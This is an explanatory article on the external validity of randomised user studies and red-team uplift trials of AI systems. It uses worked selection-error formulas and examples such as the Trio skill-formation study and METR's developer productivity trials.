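# External validity of volunteer-based randomised user studies and red-team trials of AI systems

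## What randomised user studies and red-team trials measure

In a randomised user study of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers randomly choose which participants may use an AI system, then compare how the groups do. In a red-team trial, recruited people try to make an AI system fail or to use it for a harmful task. Companies and governments draw on both when they decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. Participants have usually agreed to take part, and the researchers tell them when and how to use the AI. External validity is the degree to which the results hold for other people, settings, versions of the system, outcomes and times.

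One such study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested whether an AI assistant changes how well software developers learn a new tool. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that manage several waiting jobs at once. All of them completed two coding tasks with Trio, some participants using the assistant and others coding by hand, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower, a gap that Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, equates to nearly two letter grades. The AI group finished the tasks slightly faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a later paper that relies on the experiment, reports the quiz gap as 0.738 standard deviations with a p-value of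 0.010, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about one time in a hundred if the AI made no difference.

Researchers call this kind of result uplift, meaning the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison. Despite its name, uplift can be negative, as it was here.

### Potential outcomes and the people who stay away

A developer in the Trio experiment has two possible quiz scores, which statisticians call her potential outcomes: the score she would get after working with the AI, Y(1), and the score she would get after working by hand, Y(0). The effect of the AI on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she can learn Trio for the first time only once.

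A trial can, however, estimate an average effect. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) distinguish two such averages. The average effect among the volunteers is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the study. The average effect in the target population is the same mean over everyone the decision is about. An invented example with eight developers shows how much the two can differ.

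| Developer | Joins the study | Score with AI | Score without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| B | yes | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| C | yes | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| D | yes | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| E, F, G and H (each) | no | 70 | 45 | +25 |

The average effect is −15 points among the four volunteers and +5 points among all eight developers. The researchers cannot observe either number directly. They randomly assign two of the four volunteers to the AI group, and there are six possible pairs. If they draw A and C, the AI group averages 45, the other two average 75, and the difference is −30. If they draw B and D, the difference is 0. Over all six pairs, the differences average exactly −15, the volunteers' average effect. Randomisation makes a stronger programmer, or one who is keener on AI, equally likely to end up in either group, so the comparison differs from that effect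 only by chance. This error tends to shrink as more volunteers join.

The random draw excludes E, F, G and H because they had already stayed out of the study, so their scores could not affect its result. Recruiting four thousand volunteers like A to D would make the estimate of −15 more precise but bring it no closer to +5. The size of the gap depends on how many people stay out and how differently the AI affects them.

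Abadie and colleagues express the same point as two assumptions. If participants are randomly assigned to groups, the difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the average effect among those participants. Treating it as an unbiased estimate of the population's average effect also requires assuming that the researchers drew the participants at random from the population, but volunteers choose themselves. The p-value of 0.010 in the Trio experiment therefore accounts for chance in the assignment but not for self-selection into the study.

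Random assignment also doesn't protect comparisons between groups it did not create. InfoQ reports that developers who used the assistant for conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, and perhaps the better programmers chose to ask conceptual questions, so the gap doesn't establish that asking such questions preserves learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* treats the average effect as causal "in that setting" and the difference between these two groups as only descriptive, which seems right.

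### Internal, external and construct validity

The standard vocabulary for these limits comes from a textbook on experiments. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. A design is not valid in itself, because the same experiment can support one conclusion well and another badly. Calling the Trio experiment valid therefore requires specifying the conclusion. Of their four types of validity, statistical conclusion validity concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together, which is a matter of sample size and sound statistics. Disputes about volunteers mostly concern the other three.

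Internal validity is the extent to which the treatment caused the difference that the researchers found, for the people and conditions studied. A common threat to it in AI trials is contamination, which happens when people assigned to work without AI use it anyway. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. One expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group can rarely get the drug. A participant with an internet connection can open a chatbot in another tab. If many in the control group do, the assignment was still random, but the difference between the groups no longer measures the effect of using AI compared with working without it.

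External validity is how far an effect measured in a study holds for other people, settings, versions of the treatment, outcomes and times. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) asked recruited developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers web requests, as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. A manager who expects the same gain from her own team, which maintains an old and tangled system, is applying the result to different people, a different task and probably a different tool. Her inference can fail even if the experiment was flawless. Some such inferences do fail, and Paskov and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues as a case where access to AI did not raise performance.

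Construct validity is the extent to which a study's tasks and measures capture what the study claims to measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic tutor built on the language model GPT-4 raised their scores on assisted practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. If the researchers had used only the practice scores to measure learning, they would have reported a large gain where the exam showed a loss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in an experiment with logic puzzles, where performance with AI help systematically overestimated the same people's later performance without it.

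Construct and external validity are easy to confuse. *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, treats construct validity as representation and external validity as extrapolation. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied legal work with law students, because practising lawyers cost too much. Calling these participants "lawyers" in the write-up would be a failure of construct validity, because the label is wrong. If they are correctly described as students but a law firm applies the result to its partners, the firm is extrapolating and relies on the study's external validity.

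A design choice often helps one kind of validity and hurts another. Shadish and colleagues give the example of standardising a treatment, which makes it clearer what the treatment was but weakens inference to practical settings where it isn't standardised. The same applies to an AI trial that gives everyone the same model, the same instructions and half an hour.

### Volunteer trials, red-team trials and field studies

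A volunteer trial is a randomised study whose participants all agreed beforehand to accept either condition. It estimates how much the AI changed the outcome, on average, among people who joined, relative to the comparison that the researchers chose. The result depends as much on that comparison as on the AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared structured AI agents with a minimally prompted chatbot, which cannot show how either affects a patient who would otherwise use no AI. The result also depends on who is recruited. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), three survey companies emailed members of their panels and offered the usual pay for about 20 minutes at a computer. People who ignore such emails may work quite differently from those who answer them. The 16 studies that Paskov and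 colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and most recruited people who were easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

Red-team trials test whether people can find a failure. One success proves that the failure exists, but many unsuccessful attempts are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since somebody with more time or a different plan might still succeed. If each attempt to break a safeguard independently has a 2% chance of working, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. The 64% figure is relevant to whether the safeguard can break, and the 2% figure to how a typical attempt goes. Narrow tasks also limit what can be inferred from a trial. As one expert told Paskov and colleagues, researchers have to restrict the routes to misuse in order to study anything, and finding no uplift on one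 route does not rule it out on the others. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. Without a control group, a red-team trial cannot show whether a participant who completed a harmful task with AI would have managed it with a search engine. If researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group, they can estimate uplift as well, though the same reservations about who volunteered apply.

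In a field study, which may or may not be randomised, researchers examine what happens when people use AI for their own purposes in their ordinary work or life. This brings the people and tasks closer to those that matter, but often makes cause and effect harder to establish. *When the Scaffold Stays On* compares practice styles across cohorts of users and concludes that these tests establish something narrower than an effect of AI. For causal evidence, it relies on the Trio experiment, which means extrapolating from 52 developers learning one library to a different population practising different skills.

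Field studies can also have strong internal validity. Shadish and colleagues warn against equating internal validity with the laboratory and external validity with the field. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 42 instructors and 7,200 students in real courses. The trial randomised which courses adopted an AI innovation, and every student in a course had equal access to it, including students who refused to share their data for research. This design shifted much of the self-selection from students to instructors, who had to be willing to change their courses.

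*Using Experiments to Correct for Selection in Observational Studies* (2020) argues that when a volunteer trial and a field study without randomisation give clearly different estimates of the same quantity, either the people who used the treatment in the field differed from those who did not, or the people in the experiment did not represent the population. Researchers cannot tell which from the data alone, so they have to argue for one explanation on other grounds.

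### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Medical researchers faced this tension between control and ordinary use long before AI. In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) argued that most trials of treatments were inadequately formulated because they might be aimed at either of two quite different problems. An explanatory trial seeks understanding by testing whether a treatment has the effect that a theory predicts, while a pragmatic trial is meant to help people choose between treatments. *Making trials matter* draws the now familiar distinction between whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions and whether it does work in normal practice.

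Schwartz and Lellouch imagined a drug, taken for 30 days before radiotherapy, that might make tumours more sensitive to radiation. If researchers want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours, they should make the comparison group wait 30 days too, so that the drug is the only difference. If they want to know which course of treatment to offer, they should start the comparison group's radiotherapy at once, since that is what a doctor would do. A two-group trial cannot answer both questions, but *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* points out that a three-group trial could.

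Designers of AI trials face the same choice in less dramatic forms. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, participants in the AI group worked through a tutorial on the assistant. For an explanatory purpose, the control group should probably have had a tutorial of equal length on something else, because any warm-up might help. For an employer who would introduce the assistant together with some training, the tutorial is part of the treatment, so the control group would not need one.

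Participants' expectations raise a harder version of the problem. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* recounts that in eighteenth-century Paris, Franz Mesmer proposed an open comparison between his "animal magnetism" and orthodox medicine, sure that his patients would feel better. A royal commission instead ran a blinded test of whether the magnetism existed and found no evidence that it did. Mesmer's open comparison could not have separated the effect of a physical force from that of suggestion. Researchers who study chatbots mostly have to use open comparisons, because participants know when they are talking to one. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide whether to treat the resulting expectations as a nuisance or as a feature of realistic AI use. The first is the explanatory attitude and the second the pragmatic one.

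Few trials are purely explanatory or purely pragmatic. In 2009 Thorpe and colleagues published PRECIS, a tool that rates how explanatory or pragmatic a trial is on ten features, including who may take part, how flexibly people may apply the treatment, and how closely researchers monitor compliance. The Trio experiment, with its prescribed tasks and immediate quiz, looks explanatory on most of them. The university trial is much more pragmatic. The analysis of a pragmatic trial also includes people who abandon the treatment, because people abandon treatments in real life too. This practice is now called intention-to-treat.

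Yet realistic tasks and flexible use are not enough to make a trial pragmatic in the original sense. Schwartz and Lellouch required researchers to define in advance the class of patients to which they would extend the results. Most of the AI studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed started instead with the people the researchers could reach.

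## Deciding what the result is meant to speak for

Defining the people in advance, as Schwartz and Lellouch required, specifies only part of an AI trial's target. A hypothetical software company is considering whether to give an AI coding assistant to its 2,000 junior developers next March. It also has to decide which version of the assistant it means, what the developers would use otherwise, and what would count as an improvement. The table compares the company's target with a trial it could afford to run in October.

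| | Target | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | all 2,000 junior developers | 110 who answered an email |
| AI system | the version on sale from March | the version on sale in October |
| Comparison | present tools, including free chatbots | no AI |
| Tasks | faults and new features in the company's own code | two exercises with an unfamiliar library |
| Setting | ordinary weeks with colleagues and deadlines | a quiet two-hour session |
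| Outcome | working changes delivered in three months | exercises finished in the session |
| Date | the year from March | October |

Trials rarely match their targets in every row. Each mismatch commits the company to an assumption, which it can examine only if it has filled in the middle column. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) argue that an experiment is externally valid only with respect to stated targets, because a completely different experiment should give a different result. In their own field, political science, only 11% of the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019 contained a formal analysis of external validity, and none discussed when generalising would be credible. In medicine, *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies* attributes much of the difficulty of judging external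 validity to authors who don't explicitly describe the target population and setting.

The row for people usually needs more than one entry. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* separates the target population from the source population, where researchers look for participants, and from the study population, the people who take part. If the company emails only the 600 developers at its head office, the sample can become less representative both when the company chooses that office and when 490 people don't reply.

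*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, a guide to combining medical studies, also begins with a precise target question. Reviewers then imagine each study repeated without any internal bias and write a short protocol for that idealised version. Internal bias is the difference between the real study and the idealised one, and external bias is the difference between the idealised study and the target. Separating the two helps with awkward cases, such as a study that recruited different kinds of people into its two groups, neither like the target population.

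### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

Egami and Hartman sort the possible mismatches into four dimensions. In the notation of potential outcomes, with c for the context of the study, the two effects are:

Effect in the study = average over participants of Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)

Target effect = average over the target population of Y\*(1\*, c\*) − Y\*(0\*, c\*)

The stars mark everything that may differ: the outcome, the AI system and its comparison, and the context, including the setting and date. Tasks have no dimension of their own, but they probably belong with outcomes when the task score is the outcome, and with contexts when the task is only an occasion for using the AI.

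Moving from the study's effect to the target effect takes an assumption on each dimension:

- **People.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone joined the study has nothing to do with how much the AI affects her.
- **Treatments.** The October version, compared with no AI, has the same average effect as the March version compared with present tools.
- **Outcomes.** The average effect on exercises finished in a session equals the average effect on the outcome of interest, once both are on a common scale.
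- **Contexts.** The context changes the effect only through features that the researchers have measured, which Egami and Hartman call context moderators.

Whether a characteristic is treated as belonging to people or to contexts depends on the study. If some volunteers maintain old code and others new, the researchers can see how the effect differs between them and adjust for the company's actual mix of the two groups. If everybody in the trial works on new code, the data contain nothing about old code, and the age of the code is a problem of context. The date is nearly always a problem of context, because a short trial covers only one point in time.

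Skill with AI is harder to classify. Egami and Hartman require that the treatment not affect a context moderator. A developer's skill before the trial meets that condition, but skill she gains because the company gave her the assistant is an effect of the treatment, so it does not.

Researchers can sometimes correct for differences between participants and the target population after a trial has ended. Egami and Hartman think the assumptions about treatments and outcomes are much harder to justify at that stage, so they advise designing both to be as close to the target as possible. Their example is a laboratory experiment in Zimbabwe in which Young (2019) tested whether fear makes opposition supporters less willing to dissent. For practical and ethical reasons she could not measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she used hypothetical questions and a low-risk act, wearing a wristband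 with a pro-democracy slogan. Reweighting her 671 participants could not correct for the difference between wearing a wristband and attending a meeting.

When defining a target, researchers should also specify whether they need the size of the effect or only its direction. The company needs the size because it has to weigh the gain against a licence fee. A psychologist testing a theory that assistance impairs learning may need only the direction, and Egami and Hartman show how to generalise that under weaker assumptions than generalising the size requires.

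### What people who run these studies report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they had approached. Thirteen of the 16 worked at universities or independent research institutions and only one at an AI company. They discussed 16 studies, of which six were on biology or biological risk and seven were at least partly about worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, but only three studies had more than 1,000 participants. Interviewees suggested other interviewees, and nearly all of their institutions were American, so the interviews are themselves a convenience sample. They are good evidence that a problem occurs, though weak evidence of its frequency. The March 2026 edition, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, is a RAND working paper and may not have had formal peer review.

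The interviewees found it hard to recruit participants who match the target population, because real attackers are out of reach and professionals such as lawyers are expensive. Some researchers also choose a more uniform group because its results vary less and fewer participants drop out. This makes the estimate more precise but the sample less like the target population.

Even a representative sample may not stay representative, because people are still learning to use AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can select participants by skill, randomise separately within levels of skill, or train everyone first. Training everyone suits a trial meant to represent a company that will train its staff, but makes the trial less representative of a company that will only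 give its staff a login.

Comparison conditions also change. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so the measured benefit of Copilot was always relative to some earlier tool. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition (the comparison group within a study) from the baseline (the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time). Researchers may choose a sensible control condition and still report the uplift against an outdated baseline.

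The most consequential confusion they describe is about what period a result applies to. Another interviewee distinguished the question "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" from one that people concerned with safety often want answered. That second question is how well users would perform if a company launched the model and those users then became much better at using AI over the next few years. Most trials estimate an answer to the first question.

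The uplift a trial measures could differ greatly from the uplift that matters for a decision. Suppose a trial on the day of release estimates that 8% of ordinary users can complete a hazardous planning task with a search engine and 10% with a new model, an uplift of 2 percentage points. Two years later, people have learned to use the model well and 25% succeed with it, but 20% succeed with a free model that anyone can download. The uplift is now 17 points over the search engine and 5 points over the free model. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has added to the danger needs the 17-point figure. If it is deciding whether to allow this one model, and cannot withdraw the free one, it needs the 5-point figure.

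Updating the baseline can hide a gradual rise in the success rate, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If each of four successive models raises the rate by 5 percentage points over the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, yet the total rise is 20 points. Reporting uplift against both a fixed baseline and a current one would avoid this, although each extra control group costs money. Repeating a trial for every new model is also harder than rerunning an automated benchmark, because researchers have to recruit new participants each time.

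### Which validity comes first

No affordable trial will match its target in every respect, so researchers have to decide which mismatches to tolerate. They have argued for decades over whether a reliable causal comparison should take priority over resemblance to the target.

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the "basic minimum" without which nobody can interpret an experiment. If the developers with the assistant were already better programmers, the company hasn't shown an effect that it could extend to anyone else. Campbell and Stanley thought the question of external validity is never completely answerable, but their ideal was still a design strong in both kinds of validity, particularly in research on teaching, where the purpose is to apply the results in known settings. Shadish and colleagues report that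 Campbell later recalled introducing the concept of external validity partly because students believed randomisation took care of every threat.

*Threats to validity of Research Design* recounts that Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist at Stanford, opposed putting internal validity first. His 1982 book on evaluating social programmes treated inference to the target as the purpose of an evaluation. People commission evaluations because they have to decide about pupils, schools and versions of a programme that were not in the study, and a secure answer about the wrong ones may be of little use to them. *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975), his earlier review of research on how a treatment's effect depends on the person who receives it, helps to explain this emphasis. The more effects differ between people, the less a decision-maker can learn about one group from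 another group's average.

Shadish and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and extended external validity to cover treatments and outcome measures as well as people and settings. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes the same dispute among economists, some of whom hold that little can be learned without internal validity, while others want more emphasis on external validity. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel give a different reason not to neglect external and construct validity. They argue that a causal claim has to name the cause and the conditions under which it operates, and that internal validity alone establishes neither. For example, a company that knows only that "something about being in the AI group" raised output doesn't know what to buy to get the same effect.

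Campbell and Stanley are right that a difference that reflects only prior ability is worthless, however typical the participants are. But real studies usually have both internal and external error, and whether removing the last of the internal error justifies making a study less like its target depends on how large each error is.

### Adding up the errors

Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, put the two errors on one scale. They define total error as the average effect in the population minus the study's estimate, and split it into two parts:

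Total error = (population effect − effect among participants) + (effect among participants − estimate)

The first bracket is sample selection error and the second is treatment imbalance, meaning that people who got the treatment differed from those who did not. Each has one component due to characteristics the researchers observed, such as years of experience, and another due to characteristics they did not, such as enthusiasm. Random assignment makes both components of treatment imbalance zero on average, though not necessarily in any single trial, but it does not change selection error.

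Selection error equals the share of the population outside the study, multiplied by the difference between the effect on outsiders and the effect on participants. In the earlier example of eight developers, A to H, half stayed out. The AI would raise the outsiders' scores by 25 points but lowers the participants' scores by 15, so the selection error is ½ × (25 + 15) = 20 points. If the random draw gives A and C the AI, the estimate is −30, the imbalance is 15 and the total error is 35. If it gives B and D the AI, the estimate is 0, the imbalance is −15 and the total error is 5. This second estimate is 15 points wrong about the volunteers, but it is closer to the population effect of +5 than the volunteers' true effect of −15 is, because the two errors partly cancel.

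Under the formula, selection error disappears if the study includes everybody, if the effect is the same inside and outside the study, or if the population of interest is redefined as the participants. Imai and colleagues observe that medical researchers sometimes take the third approach. This is legitimate if they limit their conclusions to the participants, but a company reintroduces the error if it uses "the effect in our sample" to budget for 2,000 developers.

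Imai and colleagues illustrate the split with two studies of breast cancer. The US National Institutes of Health randomly assigned 237 women to mastectomy or to breast conservation (roughly, removal of the tumour followed by radiation). All of them had agreed to take part and could travel for follow-up visits, so this study was more exposed to selection error. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) used records of about 5,000 patients, including nearly all women diagnosed in five states and four metropolitan areas. These patients had not been randomly assigned, so this study was more exposed to imbalance between the treatment groups. The GAO found that survival after the two treatments was similar in the broader population, as it had been in randomised trials. Because the designs had different weaknesses, their agreement is more reassuring than a second trial of similar volunteers would have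 been. Imai and colleagues conclude that neither experimental nor observational research is better in general.

Their decomposition leaves out measurement error, missing data and participants who don't comply. It covers differences between the participants and the target population, but no other mismatch with the target. An AI trial can add errors from an outdated model, an artificial outcome and an unusual setting. These errors may also cancel, but that can't be assumed.

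### When the less controlled study is nearer

Suppose the target effect is 5 points on a 100-point measure of performance. A tightly controlled trial correctly finds an effect of 12 points for its volunteers, who are unusually keen to use the AI. A field study covers the whole target population, but employees choose whether to use the AI, and more capable employees choose it more often. This confounding adds 3 points, so the field study finds an effect of 8. The trial has better internal validity, but its estimate is 7 points off the target effect, compared with 3 for the field study.

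Different numbers reverse the result.

| | Trial finds | Trial misses by | Field study finds | Field study misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| More typical volunteers | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Heavier confounding | 12 | 7 | 15 | 10 |

The table leaves out chance, which matters in small trials. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial that splits 110 participants evenly (the median size in the interview study) has a standard error of about 3.8 points. In the case with more typical volunteers, where the trial's selection error is only 1 point, the two errors combine to give a typical error (the root mean square) of about 3.9 points. That is still worse than the field study's 3 points, if the field study is large enough for chance to be negligible. The trial needs slightly more than 200 participants to have the smaller typical error.

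In practice nobody knows that the target effect is 5, and the trial's standard error doesn't measure selection error or confounding in the field estimate, so researchers have to judge both indirectly. If the most eager and most reluctant volunteers gained about equally, the selection error is probably modest, though people more reluctant than any volunteer could still respond differently. If the field estimate falls from 15 to 8 when analysts adjust for recorded ability, unrecorded ability may well be inflating the 8.

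Control and realism conflict most directly over how long a study runs and how freely participants can act. Paskov and colleagues note that longer studies of ordinary use come closer to real life but give participants more chance to share AI techniques or use forbidden tools, and give the developer more time to change the model. Paying participants for good performance can imitate real motives but also tempt the control group to cheat. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) gives the example of a study in a real classroom, where students may change classes or drop out halfway through. A laboratory study avoids much of that, but its result may hold only for a very narrow range of contexts.

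Other choices improve both. Randomising novices and experienced users separately (blocking) prevents an imbalance in experience between the groups and, if the trial is large enough, shows whether the effect differs with experience. Using the company's existing records to measure the outcome it cares about makes the result more relevant without weakening the random assignment.

A phased introduction can show even more. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this an underused opportunity, because companies often cannot give everyone a new tool at once anyway. If the company in the opening example receives 500 licences a month from March, it can draw lots to decide which teams get them first and compare those teams with the ones still waiting. The comparison then includes developers who would never have answered an email, working on their own code with the version the company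 has bought. If managers choose the first teams instead, they may pick the most enthusiastic, which would confound the comparison again. Even with a lottery, the comparison ends in June, when the last teams get their licences, so it cannot show how the assistant affects people who have used it for a year.

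## Recruiting volunteers and measuring how they differ from those who stay away

A company can randomise its own teams because it decides which tools they get. Outside researchers have to ask people to take part, and most decline or never reply.

### How large the selection error is

Let p be the share of the target population that takes part. The population effect is then a weighted average:

Population effect = p × effect on participants + (1 − p) × effect on non-participants

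Subtracting this from the effect on participants gives the selection error:

Effect on participants − population effect = (1 − p) × (effect on participants − effect on non-participants)

This is Imai and colleagues' selection error with the sign reversed. It is −20 points for the earlier developers A to H, half of whom joined.

A second formula gives the same number from the covariance between joining and the effect, which measures whether the two go together. Let S equal 1 for people who join and 0 for people who don't. The covariance is the average of S × effect, minus the average of S times the average effect. Non-participants contribute zero to the first average, so it equals p × effect on participants. The second term is p × population effect. The covariance is therefore p times the selection error, and

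Selection error = Cov(participation, effect) / p

For the eight developers the covariance is −7.5 − 2.5 = −10, and dividing by ½ gives −20 again.

The second formula contains only participation and the effect, so age and skill matter only if the effect varies with them. Suppose half of a company's developers are junior, but 80% of the volunteers are. If the AI saves everybody 10 minutes a task, the volunteers' average matches the company's. If it saves juniors 14 minutes and seniors 6, the volunteers save 12.4 minutes on average and the whole company 10. A table comparing the volunteers' ages and experience with the population's can therefore show differences that don't affect the estimate. It can also miss differences that do, because even a sample with the right number of juniors may consist of people who gain more from AI than others with the same experience.

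Whether the AI's effect differs between volunteers and non-volunteers can depend on whether it is measured as a percentage or in minutes. If the AI cuts the time each task takes by 20%, a study whose volunteers work on shorter tasks than non-volunteers will estimate the percentage correctly but underestimate the average minutes saved per task in the wider population.

In a third version of the formula, which uses a correlation r in place of the covariance, the selection error is r × √((1 − p)/p) × the standard deviation of the effect across people. The formula does not include the number of volunteers. If half the population takes part (p = 0.5), the square root is 1. If 2% takes part (p = 0.02), it is 7, so a correlation of only 0.05 moves the volunteers' average by 0.35 standard deviations.

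### Sixteen developers in early 2025

The best-documented example of this problem comes from two trials by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which Paskov and colleagues cited as a case where access to AI did not raise performance.

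The researchers wanted experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and help to write. They used their professional networks, posted on Reddit, and searched GitHub, a site that hosts such projects, for active contributors to popular ones. Fifty-one developers filled in a form to express interest. The researchers kept about 20 who had contributed enough to their projects and were able to take part. Several of these left early for reasons unrelated to the study, and the remaining 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

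Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as faults to repair, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, task by task, whether the developer could use AI, so every developer worked under both conditions. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Selection could occur both when developers decided to join and when they chose which tasks to list.

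The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To compare tasks of similar difficulty, the researchers adjusted for how long each developer had expected the task to take without AI. Allowing AI increased completion time by 19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%). The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

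Becker and colleagues caution against generalising from the slowdown they found. The projects were large and old, averaging more than 1.1 million lines of code, and their developers knew them very well. The researchers found some evidence that both features contributed to the result, which they consider compatible with substantial gains on small new projects.

### The second trial

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 to find out how newer tools had changed the results. Ten of the original developers came back, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

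| | Early 2025 | Later trial, returning developers | Later trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that the work went faster, so METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread. The original group's estimate moved by 37 percentage points, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged", apparently mistaking −18% for another slowdown.

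That movement is still poor evidence of how much the tools improved. Both later intervals include zero, and the comparison is between 16 developers and the ten of them who were willing to return for a third of the pay. METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because some work never entered the data. By late 2025 many developers were using coding agents (AI tools such as Claude Code and Codex that carry out a programming job over many steps) and had become reluctant to work without them.

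Some developers refused to take part. METR reports that a growing share did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when they could choose the work and METR paid for it. One member of the original group wrote that they felt torn between helping with the research and enjoying AI. When such people stay away, the comparison is still fair for those who join, but it describes a different group of developers.

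Others joined but withheld some of their work. When METR surveyed its participants, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller than the share of developers who withheld them. Developers made these choices before the coin flip, so it still divided the submitted tasks fairly between the two conditions. The same selection formulas apply, with tasks in place of people.

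Tasks that developers left unfinished are a more serious problem, because they were lost after random assignment. METR says some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Suppose each condition receives ten short tasks and ten long ones, which take 2 and 8 hours each without AI and half as long with it. If the developers finish everything, the averages are 5 hours without AI and 2.5 with it. If they abandon all the long tasks assigned to be done without AI, the first average falls to 2 hours, and AI appears to make the work 25% slower. This is an error of internal validity, because the comparison is wrong even for the people and tasks in the trial.

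Adjusting for developers' forecasts of task length, as Becker and colleagues did in the first trial, removes much of this distortion if the developers knew in advance which tasks would be long. It can't correct for abandoned tasks that turned out to be harder than expected.

The first trial had lost few tasks in this way. Three developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI, and four failed to finish six with it. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, AI still increased the time by 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because the tasks proved too hard, and told the researchers that whether AI was allowed was not the reason. Although each task had an equal chance of being assigned to either condition, 55% of the completed tasks were ones with AI allowed. If all 24 dropped tasks had been tasks without AI, the original split would have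 been 142 to 141. The imbalance may well be a coincidence, as the researchers calculate that chance alone produces a split as uneven as 55 to 45 about one time in ten. Reporting dropped tasks separately for each condition would show whether they explain the imbalance.

### Whether METR's estimate is a lower bound

METR concludes that its later estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up, because the missing people and tasks are the ones with the highest expected gains. By the covariance formula, this holds only if the missing people and tasks also have higher actual gains. METR observed only that participation varied with the gains developers expected, and in early 2025 developers expected AI to speed them up when it actually slowed them down.

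The developers were nevertheless better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at predicting the size of the gain. Becker and colleagues sorted the first trial's tasks by how much time the developers expected AI to save. The slowdown shrank as the expected saving grew, and it disappeared for tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the second trial's released data. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour and by 5% on the rest, against 6% overall. This contrast is suggestive at best, because TFD tried other cut-offs, favoured a larger difference when choosing one, and gives no confidence intervals. Still, the results of both trials are in the direction that METR's argument requires.

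As an invented example, suppose developers submit 60% of their tasks, on which AI changes the time by −4%, and withhold 40%, on which it would change the time by −40%. The average over all tasks is 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−40) = −18.4%. The trial would understate the time saved by 14.4 percentage points, which matches the first formula (0.4 × (−4 + 40)). The size of this error depends heavily on the figure for the withheld tasks, which nobody has measured.

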